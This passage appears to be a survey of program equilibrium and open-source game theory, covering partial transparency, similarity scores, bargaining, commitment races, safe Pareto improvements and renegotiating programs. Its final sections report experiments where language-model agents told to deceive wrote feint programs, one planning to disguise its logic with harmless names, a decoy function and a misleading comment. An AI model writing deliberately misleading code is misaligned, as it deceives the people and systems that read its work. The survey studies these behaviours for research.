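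An imperfect check on the code can restore cooperation. Suppose that, with probability c, it catches a mismatch between the code a player displays and the code that runs, in time to alert the opponent's program, which then defects. A player who displays FairBot and runs DefectBot averages 4(1 − c) + c = 4 − 3c, which is no more than the 3 from mutual cooperation if c is at least 1/3. If the result arrives only after both programs have acted, the check deters cheating only if there is a penalty.

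*Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) shows that such a check doesn't require revealing the code. It concerns mechanisms, which are rules that turn players' messages into an outcome. The designer first publishes a message that commits to a hidden mechanism, and later publishes the outcome with a second message. If the designer didn't follow the committed mechanism, the players find out through a public test. In a program game, a player would also need some evidence of how the hidden program acts, since knowing only that the code hasn't changed gives the player no reason to cooperate.

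### How much information cooperation needs

Duclaux and colleagues also study levels of information between none and full, using the eight-program library from their full-transparency experiments. Their transparency maps assign more probability to programs that resemble the submitted one. Each program's probability is proportional to e^(−d/T), where d is its distance from the submitted program and T is the temperature. A higher temperature makes the belief about the submitted program vaguer.

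They measure the distance between two programs in two ways. For behavioural signals, it is the number of opponents in the library against which the programs act differently. For syntactic signals, it is the number of edits needed to turn one program's code structure into the other's, divided by the size of the larger structure. To compare the two kinds of signal, they define a transparency level, which is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes on average. It runs from 0 for no information to 1 for full transparency.

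Each program works out what it would do against every candidate in its belief. It cooperates if the candidates it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least α, the caution level.

For example, behavioural signals with T = 1 correspond to a transparency level of about 0.54. At that level, when the opponent submits DUPOC, the belief assigns 67% probability to DUPOC, 9% each to TitForTatBot, OBot and CUPOD, and the rest to the other four programs. DUPOC would cooperate only with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and a copy of itself, which together have 77% of the probability. Two DUPOCs therefore cooperate at caution 0.7 but defect at caution 0.8.

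At caution 0.8, two TitForTatBots still cooperate and are in equilibrium. They wouldn't be in equilibrium with full transparency, because OBot would exploit TitForTatBot. Here the belief about OBot assigns a 24% probability to DefectBot, which is enough to make TitForTatBot defect. But if the transparency level falls below about 0.48, DUPOC defects against TitForTatBot while TitForTatBot cooperates, so two TitForTatBots are no longer in equilibrium.

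The table shows the lowest transparency level, in steps of 0.01, at which Duclaux and colleagues find an equilibrium with full cooperation.

| Caution level | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

More cautious programs need more information to cooperate. When caution is 0.7 or less, syntactic signals allow cooperation at a lower transparency level than behavioural signals do, but when caution is 0.8 or 0.9, syntactic signals require a higher level.

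In simulations of replicator dynamics, every population at or above the threshold reached full cooperation. None below it did, and most of those ended in mutual defection. With behavioural signals, populations in three narrow ranges of low transparency instead cycled among CUPOD, DUPOC, EBot and TitForTatBot, with mutual cooperation about 20% of the time.

The threshold is 1 at caution 1 because, below full transparency, every belief gives each of the eight programs a nonzero probability. A program with caution 1 cooperates only if it would cooperate with all eight, and only CooperateBot would.

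The other thresholds also depend on how the programs use their beliefs. Every other program in the library is at a positive distance from the submitted program, so the submitted program is always the most probable candidate. If all eight programs considered only the most probable candidate, any transparency level above zero would give the same results as full transparency. The thresholds therefore apply to programs that add up probabilities, and programs that use a different rule could cooperate with much less information.

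All these thresholds also assume an unfavourable answer to the bounded consistency problem. If the answer is favourable, programs still cooperate fully at high transparency, but no single threshold exists. At the higher caution levels, cooperative equilibria also appear in some ranges of low transparency, disappear as transparency rises, and then return. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether more transparency leads to more cooperation in general.

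### Seeing only a similarity score

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives each program only a single number that measures how different the two programs are. In the paper's main example, each player submits a threshold θ, and their program cooperates if the number it receives is at most θ. That number is the distance between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program.

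If both players submit θ = 1, both programs always cooperate. Suppose one player lowers their threshold by x, where x is at most ½. This player's program then cooperates with probability 1 − 2x, and the opponent's with probability 1 − x. The deviator's average payoff is 1 + 3(1 − x) − (1 − 2x) = 3 − x, so lowering the threshold reduces it. Raising the threshold doesn't help either, because the opponent then cooperates less often and the deviator gains nothing in return.

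This equilibrium depends on a narrow class in which a program can't cooperate less without changing its threshold, and therefore its score. If players could also submit a program that always defects but gets the same score as θ = 1, it would earn 4. Within the class, any shared threshold between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium, including θ = ½, where each program cooperates only half the time.

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem for larger classes of programs. Any outcome that gives each player at least their threat-point payoff is an equilibrium under some score. The score can be 0 if both players submit the agreed programs and 1 otherwise. This moves CliqueBot's comparison from the program into the score, and it also allows outcomes with unequal payoffs.

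More natural scores rule out unequal payoffs in the best equilibria. Suppose the score treats the players alike, is lowest for exact copies, and reveals nothing further about programs that already look very different. Then in symmetric games where each player's payoff is the sum of one amount that depends on their own action and another that depends on their opponent's, including this Prisoner's Dilemma, every equilibrium pays both players the same unless another equilibrium is better for one and no worse for the other. The main idea of the proof is that a player who earned less could submit a copy of the other player's program.

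Players may still fail to find these equilibria. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma, where full cooperation gave a payoff of −1 and full defection −5. When the networks took turns learning to respond to each other, all 26 runs ended at or near mutual defection. A network benefits from cooperating with similar opponents only if its opponent does the same, and randomly initialised networks don't. In another 28 runs, they first trained each network to do well against a copy of itself and against random networks. The networks cooperated almost fully after this stage but soon unlearned some of that cooperation. Of the 28 runs, 26 reached a partly cooperative equilibrium, and the average payoff across all 28 was −2.77.

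*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) treats similarity as the probability b that the other player makes the same deviation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who abandons mutual cooperation then gets an average payoff of b + 4(1 − b), so cooperation is stable if b is at least 1/3. The paper also gives a symmetric game that has equilibria in which both players use the same strategy when they are exact copies (b = 1), but has none for any b strictly between 0 and 1. Results for exact copies therefore don't always extend to near-identical players.

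### Translucent players

Players can have a reason to cooperate even without reading any code, if they believe a plan to defect might leak. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) gives the example of two firms that can cooperate or sue each other. Suing earns a firm r, and being sued costs it p. Each firm believes that a plan to sue will leak with probability ε and that, if it does, the other firm will sue too. If pε is greater than r, both prefer to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, defecting raises a player's payoff by 1 and the opponent's defection lowers it by 3, so both prefer to cooperate if ε is above 1/3.

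This is the same proportion as for the code check and the similarity model, because in each case the opponent has to respond to a defection at least a third of the time. But the players only believe there is a leak, and if they are wrong, nothing in the game makes the opponent respond.

Halpern and Pass ask which strategies are possible if players are rational and believe that the others would stay rational even after a deviation. They eliminate a strategy only if its best possible payoff is lower than another strategy's worst, and then repeat the test with the remaining strategies. Cooperation survives in the Prisoner's Dilemma because it can earn 3, while defection may earn only 1.

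These assumptions support fewer outcomes than program equilibrium does. Suppose two players each name a whole number from 1 to 10. Both receive the lower number, and whoever named the higher one gets an extra 0.5. Programs can keep both players at 2 by naming 1 if the other deviates, since the deviator would then get at most 1.5. A program can carry out this punishment even though its player would have no reason to choose it at the time. Naming 1 is never rational, because it always earns 1 and every other number earns at least 1.5. Once the players rule out 1, the same argument rules out 2, and so on until only 10 remains.

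*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) uses the same idea to explain why people cooperate in experiments. For example, someone who plans to defect may fear that the other person will sense their guilt.

### Choosing what to disclose

Players may also be able to choose whether to reveal a commitment. In the divorce example from Kalai and colleagues, a spouse who faces a flexible lawyer can play without a lawyer and keep their action private. Private cooperation earns 0 and private defection earns 1, while hiring a flexible lawyer earns 3, so the spouse does better by choosing to disclose. The flexible lawyer has to treat private players as defectors, because otherwise a spouse could defect privately and earn 4.

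The players may also have private information about themselves. If they can prove it, they often disclose it without any commitment, through a process economists call unravelling. The player with the most favourable information reveals it, so others suspect that a player who stays silent has something worse. The player with the next most favourable information then reveals it too, and so on until little remains hidden.

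*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) describes a case where unravelling fails. Country 1 offers to divide a territory, and country 2 can accept or go to war. Country 2 knows whether its army is weak or strong. It also has a weak point that country 1 could attack, in one of two places. Inspectors who verify the army's strength would also discover the weak point.

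Suppose the territory is worth 1, war costs each side 0.1, and country 2's army wins a war 20% of the time if it is weak and 60% if it is strong. A weak country 2 accepts any offer of at least 0.1, while a strong one needs at least 0.5. If country 1 thinks there is a 25% chance that country 2 is strong, offering 0.1 gives it an average of 0.75, compared with 0.5 from an offer that both types accept. It therefore offers 0.1, and a strong country 2 goes to war.

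Letting the inspectors in wouldn't help a strong country 2. Country 1 would raise its offer only to 0.5, which is what country 2 expects from war, and would then attack the weak point. But country 2 could make a conditional commitment to admit inspectors only if country 1 commits to leave the weak point alone and to offer 0.55 if the army is strong. With a strong army, country 2 then gets 0.55 instead of 0.5, and country 1 gets 0.45 instead of 0.3.

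DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for conditional disclosure of private information. The equilibrium payoffs are the feasible payoffs that give each player, whatever their private information, at least what they could expect if the others punished them. The punishing players share their information with one another but not with the player they punish. Without disclosure, an equilibrium must also give players no reason to act as if their private information were different, which can rule out every efficient outcome.

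The theorem assumes that nobody can disclose false information. Its commitment devices check for particular devices, as CliqueBot does, so they may punish one that would have made the same decisions. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also construct programs that extend ε-grounded FairBot to private information and more than two players. These respond to what the other programs do, and no player can gain more than a small amount by switching to a different program.

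## Bargaining when there is more than one efficient outcome

If programs don't act at random, mutual cooperation is the only outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma that both players prefer to mutual defection. It is efficient, meaning that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other, and it gives both players the same payoff. A program that can't prove that its opponent will cooperate can safely fall back on defection, which guarantees it a payoff of at least 1 and limits the opponent to at most 1.

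Bargaining problems have several efficient outcomes, and the players disagree about which is best. A player who refuses to give way can end up with less than they would have got by yielding.

### Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. Each can swerve, or dare the other to swerve by driving on.

| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 dares |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
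| Player 1 dares | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Every outcome except the crash is efficient. Swerving guarantees at least 1, while daring can lead to 0.

FairBot now swerves if it can prove that its opponent swerves against it, and otherwise dares. SwerveBot always swerves, and DareBot always dares. FairBot's action depends on proofs about actions, not on payoffs, so the three programs behave as FairBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot do in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each row below gives one program's payoffs against the three opponents.

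| | Against SwerveBot | Against FairBot | Against DareBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwerveBot | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| DareBot | 4 | 0 | 0 |

If players can submit only SwerveBot or FairBot, both always swerve, and each gets 3 in every equilibrium. Admitting DareBot creates two more equilibria, in which one player submits DareBot and gets 4 while the other submits SwerveBot and gets 1. Two FairBots are still in equilibrium, but two SwerveBots are not, because either player could get 4 by switching to DareBot. The equal payoffs in the smaller class therefore depend on excluding DareBot, which doesn't read any code, even though they seem to result from programs reading code.

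Enlarging the class further doesn't settle who gets what. The most that any program can earn is 3 against FairBot, 4 against SwerveBot and 1 against DareBot. The players already earn these amounts in the three equilibria, so all three equilibria pass the survival test.

FairBot is also a riskier choice than it was in the Prisoner's Dilemma. SwerveBot does better than FairBot against DareBot and at least as well against the other two programs. A player who thinks the opponent might submit DareBot therefore has a reason to submit SwerveBot, which gives the opponent a reason to submit DareBot. A Chicken version of PrudentBot would dare against SwerveBot and earn 4, so SwerveBot wouldn't always do as well as PrudentBot, but PrudentBot would still crash into DareBot.

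No program can avoid this dilemma. Against DareBot, a program gets 0 if it dares and 1 if it swerves, but swerving gives DareBot 4.

### Incompatible demands

Suppose two players can divide 100 between them but get nothing if they disagree. Each submits a program containing one proposed division. The program agrees to this division if it can prove that the other program agrees to it too, and otherwise walks away. If both programs contain the same division, Löb's theorem implies that they agree, just as two FairBots cooperate. This works for a 90–10 split as well as for 50–50, so there is again a wide range of equilibria, as in the folk theorem, but here the players prefer different ones.

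If each program proposes 60 for its own player, neither finds a proof and both players get nothing. A longer search wouldn't help, because the programs fail to agree even when each can analyse the other completely.

Barasz and colleagues list bargaining over multiple efficient outcomes as an open problem. They note that the natural analogues of FairBot and PrudentBot turn any finite game into a coordination or bargaining game, but they don't show how to resolve it. They expect programs that reason about probabilities to face the same difficulty, since random actions bring in all the complexities of bargaining.

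### Modal agents in other games

Alex Mennen's *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* extends modal agents to games with any finite number of players and actions. An agent now has several formulas, which together pick out exactly one action.

In Matching Pennies, this class has no equilibrium, even if players pick their agents at random. Mennen proves that, whatever mix of modal agents one player uses, the other has a modal agent that wins with probability as close to 1 as they like. The proof uses the fact that a modal agent's action eventually stops changing from level to level. A program that always takes the action that would have won at the previous level therefore wins once its opponent's action has settled. This program isn't modal, but a version that stops adjusting after some level is, and if it stops late enough, it beats every agent on a given finite list. Since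 all modal agents fit in a single numbered list, some finite part of the list carries almost all the probability in any mix, so beating that part is enough.

The problem disappears if the agents themselves can act at random, because both can then play heads half the time. Mennen shows that such agents can also improve on an inefficient equilibrium. Each agent plays its part in a better outcome if it can prove that the others will play theirs, and otherwise plays its original equilibrium strategy. The players must still build their agents around the same better outcome, and the construction doesn't determine which one.

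Mennen also studies a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the payoff for exploiting a cooperator is so high that both players would do best by tossing a coin to decide who exploits whom. Modal agents can coordinate on the result without a shared coin. One player picks an agent at random, and the other player's agent infers which one was picked from how it acts at low levels.

However, no efficient equilibrium of this game uses only agents of limited rank. If one player's mix includes an agent of highest rank, that agent must exploit one of the opponent's agents to reach an efficient outcome. The opponent could replace the exploited agent with one that recognises the highest-ranked agent and defects against it, but almost always gets the same results as the original against the rest of the mix. Mennen wasn't sure how to interpret this result, and left open whether every game of this kind has an efficient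 equilibrium.

### Commitment races

In Chicken, a driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other driver then does best to swerve. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that choose their actions purely for the expected consequences. Such agents yield to commitments they have learned about, so each has a reason to commit before learning about the others'. If two agents do this, both may commit to driving straight, and then they crash.

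Kokotajlo stresses that "first" refers to what an agent knows about the others when it commits, not to clock time. An agent that predicts its opponent's commitment and adapts to it has in effect moved second, even if it acts earlier. In a program game, players choose their programs without seeing each other's choices, so both can submit DareBot.

Commitments to fairness can clash too. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution maximises the product of the players' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of the most they could have gained.

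For example, suppose two players divide 100, but the second can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first player 66⅔ and the second 33⅓. If each player commits to the solution that favours them, their demands add up to 116⅔, and each thinks the other is demanding more than a fair share.

One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee the disaster and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the agents would be better off if they all thought longer, but each gains by committing sooner. Another objection is that destructive fights are fairly rare among humans. Kokotajlo answers that an AI system could bind itself by altering its code and might have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. These replies make a race to commit plausible but don't show how likely it is, and Kokotajlo isn't certain that the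 problem is big.

A 2025 reply, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued that a superintelligent system (ASI) could resist its opponent's influence by committing itself before simulating the opponent. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The remaining claim is that the solution might keep a small overlap between the two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

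DiGiovanni discusses a similar case in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026). Two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. Each may prefer to keep its commitment unconditional rather than promise to lower its demand if the other has made an incompatible commitment, because a system that expects its opponent to retreat has a reason to demand more.

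### Making the clash less costly

Players who can't agree on who should give way may still be able to make a clash less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the players' strategies that leaves everyone at least as well off, whatever those strategies originally were. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed an early version in unpublished work in 2016.

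Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, describe two countries that both want a desert containing oil. Each appoints a representative to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to send an army. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, gaining 5 while the other loses 5. Arming therefore strictly dominates not arming, and the representatives effectively play this game:

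| | Country 2 demands | Country 2 refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Country 1 refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If neither country is armed, the payoffs are the same except when both demand the desert. This no longer leads to war, and each country gets 1.

The countries can improve on the default by telling their representatives to leave the armies at home, but to value a clash of unarmed demands at −3, as if it were a war. The representatives then face a game with the payoffs in the table. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives never choose strictly dominated actions, that removing such actions doesn't change how they play, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The representatives will therefore clash in exactly the cases where they would have gone to war, but each country will get 1 instead of −3.

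The countries don't need to know how likely a clash is, because the change leaves neither worse off whatever the probability. If each representative independently demands the desert a quarter of the time, they clash one time in 16, and the change raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The change also doesn't affect which country gives way, so neither loses bargaining power.

Each country must make its instruction conditional on the other country giving the same instruction. Otherwise, the other country could send its army and gain 5. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that programs that read each other can implement these conditional instructions in a program equilibrium.

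The improvement is safe only compared with the default of letting the representatives play the original game. A country might do even better by ordering its representative to demand the desert unconditionally. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, Oesterheld later pointed out this gap himself. If the admissible instructions include such orders, the players need another reason to choose the safe improvement.

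Sometimes one player can make the change alone. An agent that expects threats could adopt a surrogate goal, a new goal that it cares about slightly more than its original one. This is meant to make threats target the new goal, so that carrying them out leaves the original goal unharmed. For this to work without inviting more threats, the agent must concede just as often as before.

More recent work covers commitments that don't require anyone to read code. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study promises whose violation the other players can detect by watching the game. One example is disarmament, a promise not to use certain actions. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, consider someone who wants to choose a better game for a group to play without predicting the equilibrium.

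### Programs that renegotiate

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) applies the idea to players who have beliefs about each other's programs and maximise their expected payoffs. In its main example, two AI assistants must agree on a meeting time. Slot 1 gives the first player 3 and the second player 1, slot 2 gives the first player 1 and the second player 3, and slot 3 gives each player 1. If the assistants choose different slots, both players get 0.

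If each player expects the other's program to give way to one that always chooses its own player's favourite slot, both submit such programs and get 0. This is a subjective equilibrium, in which each player's program is the best choice given that player's beliefs, even if those beliefs are wrong. Access to the other program's code doesn't prevent the failure, because neither program's choice depends on that code.

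A renegotiation program contains a default program and a rule that replaces some outcomes with others that are at least as good for everyone. It works as follows:

1. It checks whether the opponent is also a renegotiation program. If not, it runs its default program against the opponent.
2. If so, it works out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. It applies both players' replacement rules to that outcome.
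4. If the rules give the same result, it plays its part in the new outcome. Otherwise, it takes its default action.

If both rules replace a mismatch with slot 3, two stubborn assistants get 1 each instead of 0. Their default demands stay the same.

To show that players would want to renegotiate, DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that everyone is certain that nobody will punish an offer to renegotiate. This means that if renegotiation fails, the opponent acts as it would have against the default program alone. The offer then changes the outcome only when both rules agree, and in that case neither player is worse off. Each player therefore does at least as well by making the offer, and DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that indifferent players make it.

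The players' rules still have to match. If one rule replaces a mismatch with slot 1 and the other replaces it with slot 2, the original dispute returns. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by letting each program list a set of acceptable outcomes. If the two sets overlap, a shared selection rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. Players must also agree on the selection rule, but they have no reason to bargain over it because they can get the same results under any rule by adjusting their lists.

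A program's list can depend on the opponent's program. If it couldn't, a player who added a modest outcome to avoid conflict with stubborn opponents might get that outcome even against an opponent who would have accepted one that was better for the player.

With these programs, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player can secure at least their lowest payoff across all efficient outcomes. In Chicken, this is 1 for each player. Suppose both default programs dare. Player 1 adds to the list every outcome that pays player 2 exactly 1 and player 1 at least 1, and player 2 does the reverse. The additions overlap only where each gets 1, so each is guaranteed at least 1. They could reach this outcome with a joint lottery in which both swerve a third of the time and both dare otherwise.

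The guarantee only ensures that players do no worse than if they had given way completely. When two players divide 100, each player's worst efficient outcome gives everything to the other, so each is guaranteed only 0, which they already get by walking away. The guarantee matters more if disagreement is destructive. If a fight would leave each player with −30, for example, renegotiation could replace that with 0.

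Repeated renegotiation doesn't necessarily get players much more than their guaranteed payoffs. Suppose each player expects the other to concede almost everything by the last round. Each then offers only tiny improvements in every round, so they may finish barely above the guarantee. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that this can happen with any number of rounds, even if every round makes both players better off.

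### Opponents that respond to the offer

An opponent that reads code can tell a plain DareBot from a DareBot that offers to renegotiate. Suppose the opponent swerves against the plain version but dares and refuses to renegotiate against the other. Adding the offer then lowers the DareBot player's payoff from 4 to 0. DiGiovanni and colleagues exclude such opponents through their assumption about beliefs, because they find it implausible that players would punish renegotiation when it makes no difference to them.

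Other opponents have a better reason to respond. Suppose player 1's program dares by default and accepts only the outcome that pays 4 to player 1 and 1 to player 2. Player 2's program also dares by default but accepts this outcome in renegotiation, because refusing would lead to a crash and a payoff of 0. Player 1 now adds a fallback that pays 1 to each player if they can't agree on anything else. Player 2's program can then hold out for more without risk, since player 2 gets 1 whether the program accepts or refuses. If it refuses, player 1's payoff falls from 4 to 1.

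Player 2 gains nothing by refusing in this match, but a program that holds out whenever it sees a fallback does gain if some of its opponents would concede. The assumption that nobody punishes the fallback is therefore least plausible when opponents would otherwise have conceded.

DiGiovanni acknowledges in the 2026 agenda that the algorithm needs reworking because opponents can exploit its unconditional fallback. The proposed fix is to offer the fallback only if the opponent doesn't bargain harder because of it. In the example, player 2's program would then get 0 by refusing, so it would do better to accept. DiGiovanni expects the fix to be straightforward but has not yet confirmed this formally.

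The repair requires detailed access to the opponent's code. Player 1's program must work out what player 2's program would have accepted without a fallback, as well as what it accepts now. A program that receives only a similarity score or a few test results can't do this. An opponent might also use coarse information, such as whether a program renegotiates at all, and bargain harder against every program that does. Making the fallback conditional wouldn't deter such an opponent, because it never checks the condition.

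Players might also raise their demands before submitting a program, because they expect renegotiation to make conflict less harmful. DiGiovanni considers two standards that would rule this out. Under the first, a player makes the same demand whether or not the opponent in fact renegotiates. Under the second, a player makes the demand they would have made if they had known in advance that the opponent wouldn't renegotiate. A player who demands 60% from everyone, but would have demanded 50% with that knowledge, meets the first standard but not the second. Against opponents that don't renegotiate, the higher demand makes conflict more likely. Which standard opponents would insist on is an open question.

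The theorem also assumes that players choose their programs independently, so it doesn't cover a player who publishes a commitment first to influence the other. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument doesn't need this assumption, but says this needs more careful checking. Another assumption is that the players know each other's payoffs, though DiGiovanni and colleagues think conditional disclosure of private information could help relax it.

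### Coalitions

With three or more players, some can team up against the others. In one of Mennen's games, three pirates each propose a way to divide ten gold coins. If at least two proposals match, that division takes effect. Otherwise, the coins go overboard.

If all three pirates propose the same division, none can change the result alone, because the other two proposals still match. Every division is therefore an equilibrium, even one that gives a pirate nothing. But some pair of pirates can always gain by taking coins from the third. If the division is 4, 3 and 3, for example, pirates 2 and 3 can change it to 0, 5 and 5. Pirate 1 can then offer pirate 2 six coins and keep four. Mennen points out that this remains true when modal agents make the proposals, even if they can act at random.

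Barasz and colleagues raise a similar problem, in which three agents lose a prize unless a majority accepts a division of it. They find it easier to imagine two programs agreeing to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma than three agents agreeing on such a division. They also cite work by Monderer and Tennenholtz showing that cooperation can be safe from coalitions of defectors in Prisoner's Dilemmas with many players, so having many players isn't an obstacle in itself.

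DiGiovanni and colleagues extend their theorem to any number of players, but their programs renegotiate only if every player's program does. Otherwise, they fall back to their defaults. In the pirates' game, even if all three renegotiate, the theorem guarantees each pirate no more than the 0 they would get if the treasure went overboard, because an efficient division can leave any one of them with no coins.

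## Evidence from language models

People wrote the programs in the 2013 and 2014 tournaments, and theorists chose the ones in the proofs. Language models can now write programs for these games, and can read an opponent's code and predict what it will do. They can do this without matching the texts exactly, finding a formal proof or running the code. But their predictions can be wrong, so a program that relies on them may cooperate with a defector.

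### How well models read programs

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner tested whether language models can predict a program's behavior by reading its code. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, averaging 76 lines each, from a public library of Python programs. Twelve models read the programs and predicted whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

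The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. Replacing the names in the code with meaningless strings lowered this only to 84.2%, so the model wasn't relying much on helpful labels. Step-by-step reasoning helped other models a great deal. For example, Mistral Small improved from 40.2%, worse than tossing a coin, to 79.7%. The models made more mistakes about programs that act at random. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models would probably score higher.

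Suppose a program uses a model to predict the opponent's action in the match itself, then copies the prediction. If the model mispredicts each action 12% of the time, an opponent that cooperates averages 3 × 0.88 = 2.64, and one that defects averages 1 + 3 × 0.12 = 1.36. Defecting yields more only if the two error rates add up to more than 2/3, so a model far less accurate than o4-mini could still sustain cooperation.

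This calculation treats the error rate as fixed, but a player who wants to defect can choose which program to submit. The 239 strategies came from a library, and nobody wrote them to fool a language model. If the model reliably misclassifies even one defecting program as cooperative, a player can submit that program and earn 4. A high average score therefore can't show that a program guided by a model is unexploitable.

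### What models write when their code is visible

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs for a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma and for the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid and collect coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

In each of ten runs, the agents wrote new programs ten times. Before writing each one, they could study the opponent's previous program and all earlier results. Their programs also received the opponent's current code when the game began. Some agents were told only to maximise their score. Others had to do so cooperatively and without deception, and a third group was allowed to mislead opponents where that helped.

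Cooperative, deceptive and score-maximising agents all scored best against cooperative agents, which the other two types exploited moderately. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. To see how the agents adapted, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had another model, GPT-4o, compare each new program with the opponent's previous one. Only 9.9% of the new programs showed no reaction to the opponent's program. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences and rarely tried to exploit anyone. Deceptive agents tried to exploit opponents most often and were the only ones that often wrote feints, programs designed mainly to mislead. Score-maximising agents mixed defence and exploitation.

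GPT-4o also saw each agent's written plan, which the opponent did not see. Its verdicts therefore measure how often agents tried to deceive, but not whether an opponent reading the code would have noticed.

One deceptive agent in the Coin Game worked out that its opponent always walked towards the most attractive coin. It planned to predict the opponent's next move and to hide this behind harmless-sounding function names, a decoy function and a misleading comment. The resulting program contains neither the decoy nor the comment, and the prediction step is clearly visible. The program also never reads the opponent's current code but uses a rule copied from the opponent's previous program, so it would mispredict an opponent that had since changed its rule.

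Other agents' programs also used the opponent's code most in the first round of writing and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on variants of tit for tat, which respond only to the opponent's moves. Such a program is equivalent to a constant program, because it picks the same strategy for the ten-round game whatever the opponent's code is. The programs that did use the code analysed its text, which puts them in the syntactic class with CliqueBot. The experiments did not use formal verification.

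Repetition alone can sustain cooperation between tit-for-tat programs, so these results are weak evidence about the one-shot game. The same problem affects a smaller experiment in which DeepSeek-V3 wrote pairs of programs that were supposed to cooperate with similar code. The two programs in a pair came from separate requests, yet they cooperated in 85.5% of moves over ten matches of 20 rounds. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

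CliqueBots written separately would almost never match, so this looks like an improvement. But the instructions also recommended starting with cooperation and falling back on tit for tat, which would produce similar numbers without comparing code. They also suggested that a program of fewer than five lines might deserve cooperation, even though DefectBot is that short.

In the evolutionary test, the three types of agent started with equal shares of a population and competed under replicator dynamics. In the Coin Game, the agents that only maximised their score took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive agents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call these outcomes approximate program equilibria. But the test compares only three sets of instructions, so some other program might do better.

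### Strategies written in prose

Glass uses no code. In the Open-Strategy Dictator Game, each player submits a short text describing how to treat others. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and can either split them equally or take everything. A language model reads both players' texts and applies the dictator's strategy. Every strategy plays both roles against every strategy, including itself.

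Payoffs are logarithmic, so a player's first units add more to the payoff than later ones. Over the two roles, a player gets 6.87 if both share and 4.11 if both take. A player who takes from someone who shares gets 7.55, and the other gets 3.43. Each pairing is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma. It wouldn't be one if payoffs were proportional to the amounts, because sharing would then move units from one player to the other without creating any gain.

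Nine strategies took part, and some closely resemble programs from the theory. Generous always shares and Selfish always takes. Mirror shares if the other player would share with it. Chivalry follows TitForTatBot's rule and treats others as they would treat Generous. Cooperation coalition refuses to share with anyone who subsidises defectors, much as PrudentBot does.

Mirror came first with 59.06 points, just ahead of Cooperation coalition with 59.01 and Chivalry with 57.65. Generous scored 48.08 and Selfish came last with 40.43. Cooperation coalition and Chivalry took from each other because Cooperation coalition punishes unconditional generosity, which Chivalry protects. PrudentBot and TitForTatBot defect against each other for a similar reason.

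Claude Opus 4.6 made the original decisions. Two other models repeated them and agreed with it in 79 and 78 of the 81 cases. All the disagreements were about borderline judgements, such as whether a strategy counted as subsidising defectors.

The model also had to settle a case that the texts left open. When two Mirrors meet, sharing and taking are both consistent with their rule, as with two players who each submit "I cooperate if and only if he does". The model chose sharing, partly by analogy with tit for tat. If it had chosen taking, Mirror would have lost 2.76 points and fallen from first place to joint third. Mirror would also have lost the cooperation of a strategy that shares only with those whose copies share with each other. Glass acknowledges that the arena, not the strategies, determines this choice.

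The arena also prevents players from publishing one strategy and following another, because the model carries out the submitted text. The rules ban secret signals between allies, and none of the nine strategies contains an attempt to manipulate the model. Selfish is the only strategy that always takes.

### Replies to a fixed program

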